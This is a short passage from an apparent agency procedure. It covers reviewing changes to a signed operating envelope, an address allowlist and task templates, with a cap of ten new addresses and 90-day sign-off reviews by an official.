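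Staff should compare each new version with the one the official signed for, and do the same for the allowlist and the task templates. The agency allows ten new addresses between the official's reviews and blocks any more. At each 90-day review, the official receives a list of every difference from the signed envelope, with the reason for each. The official then either signs the wider envelope or has staff restore the old one.
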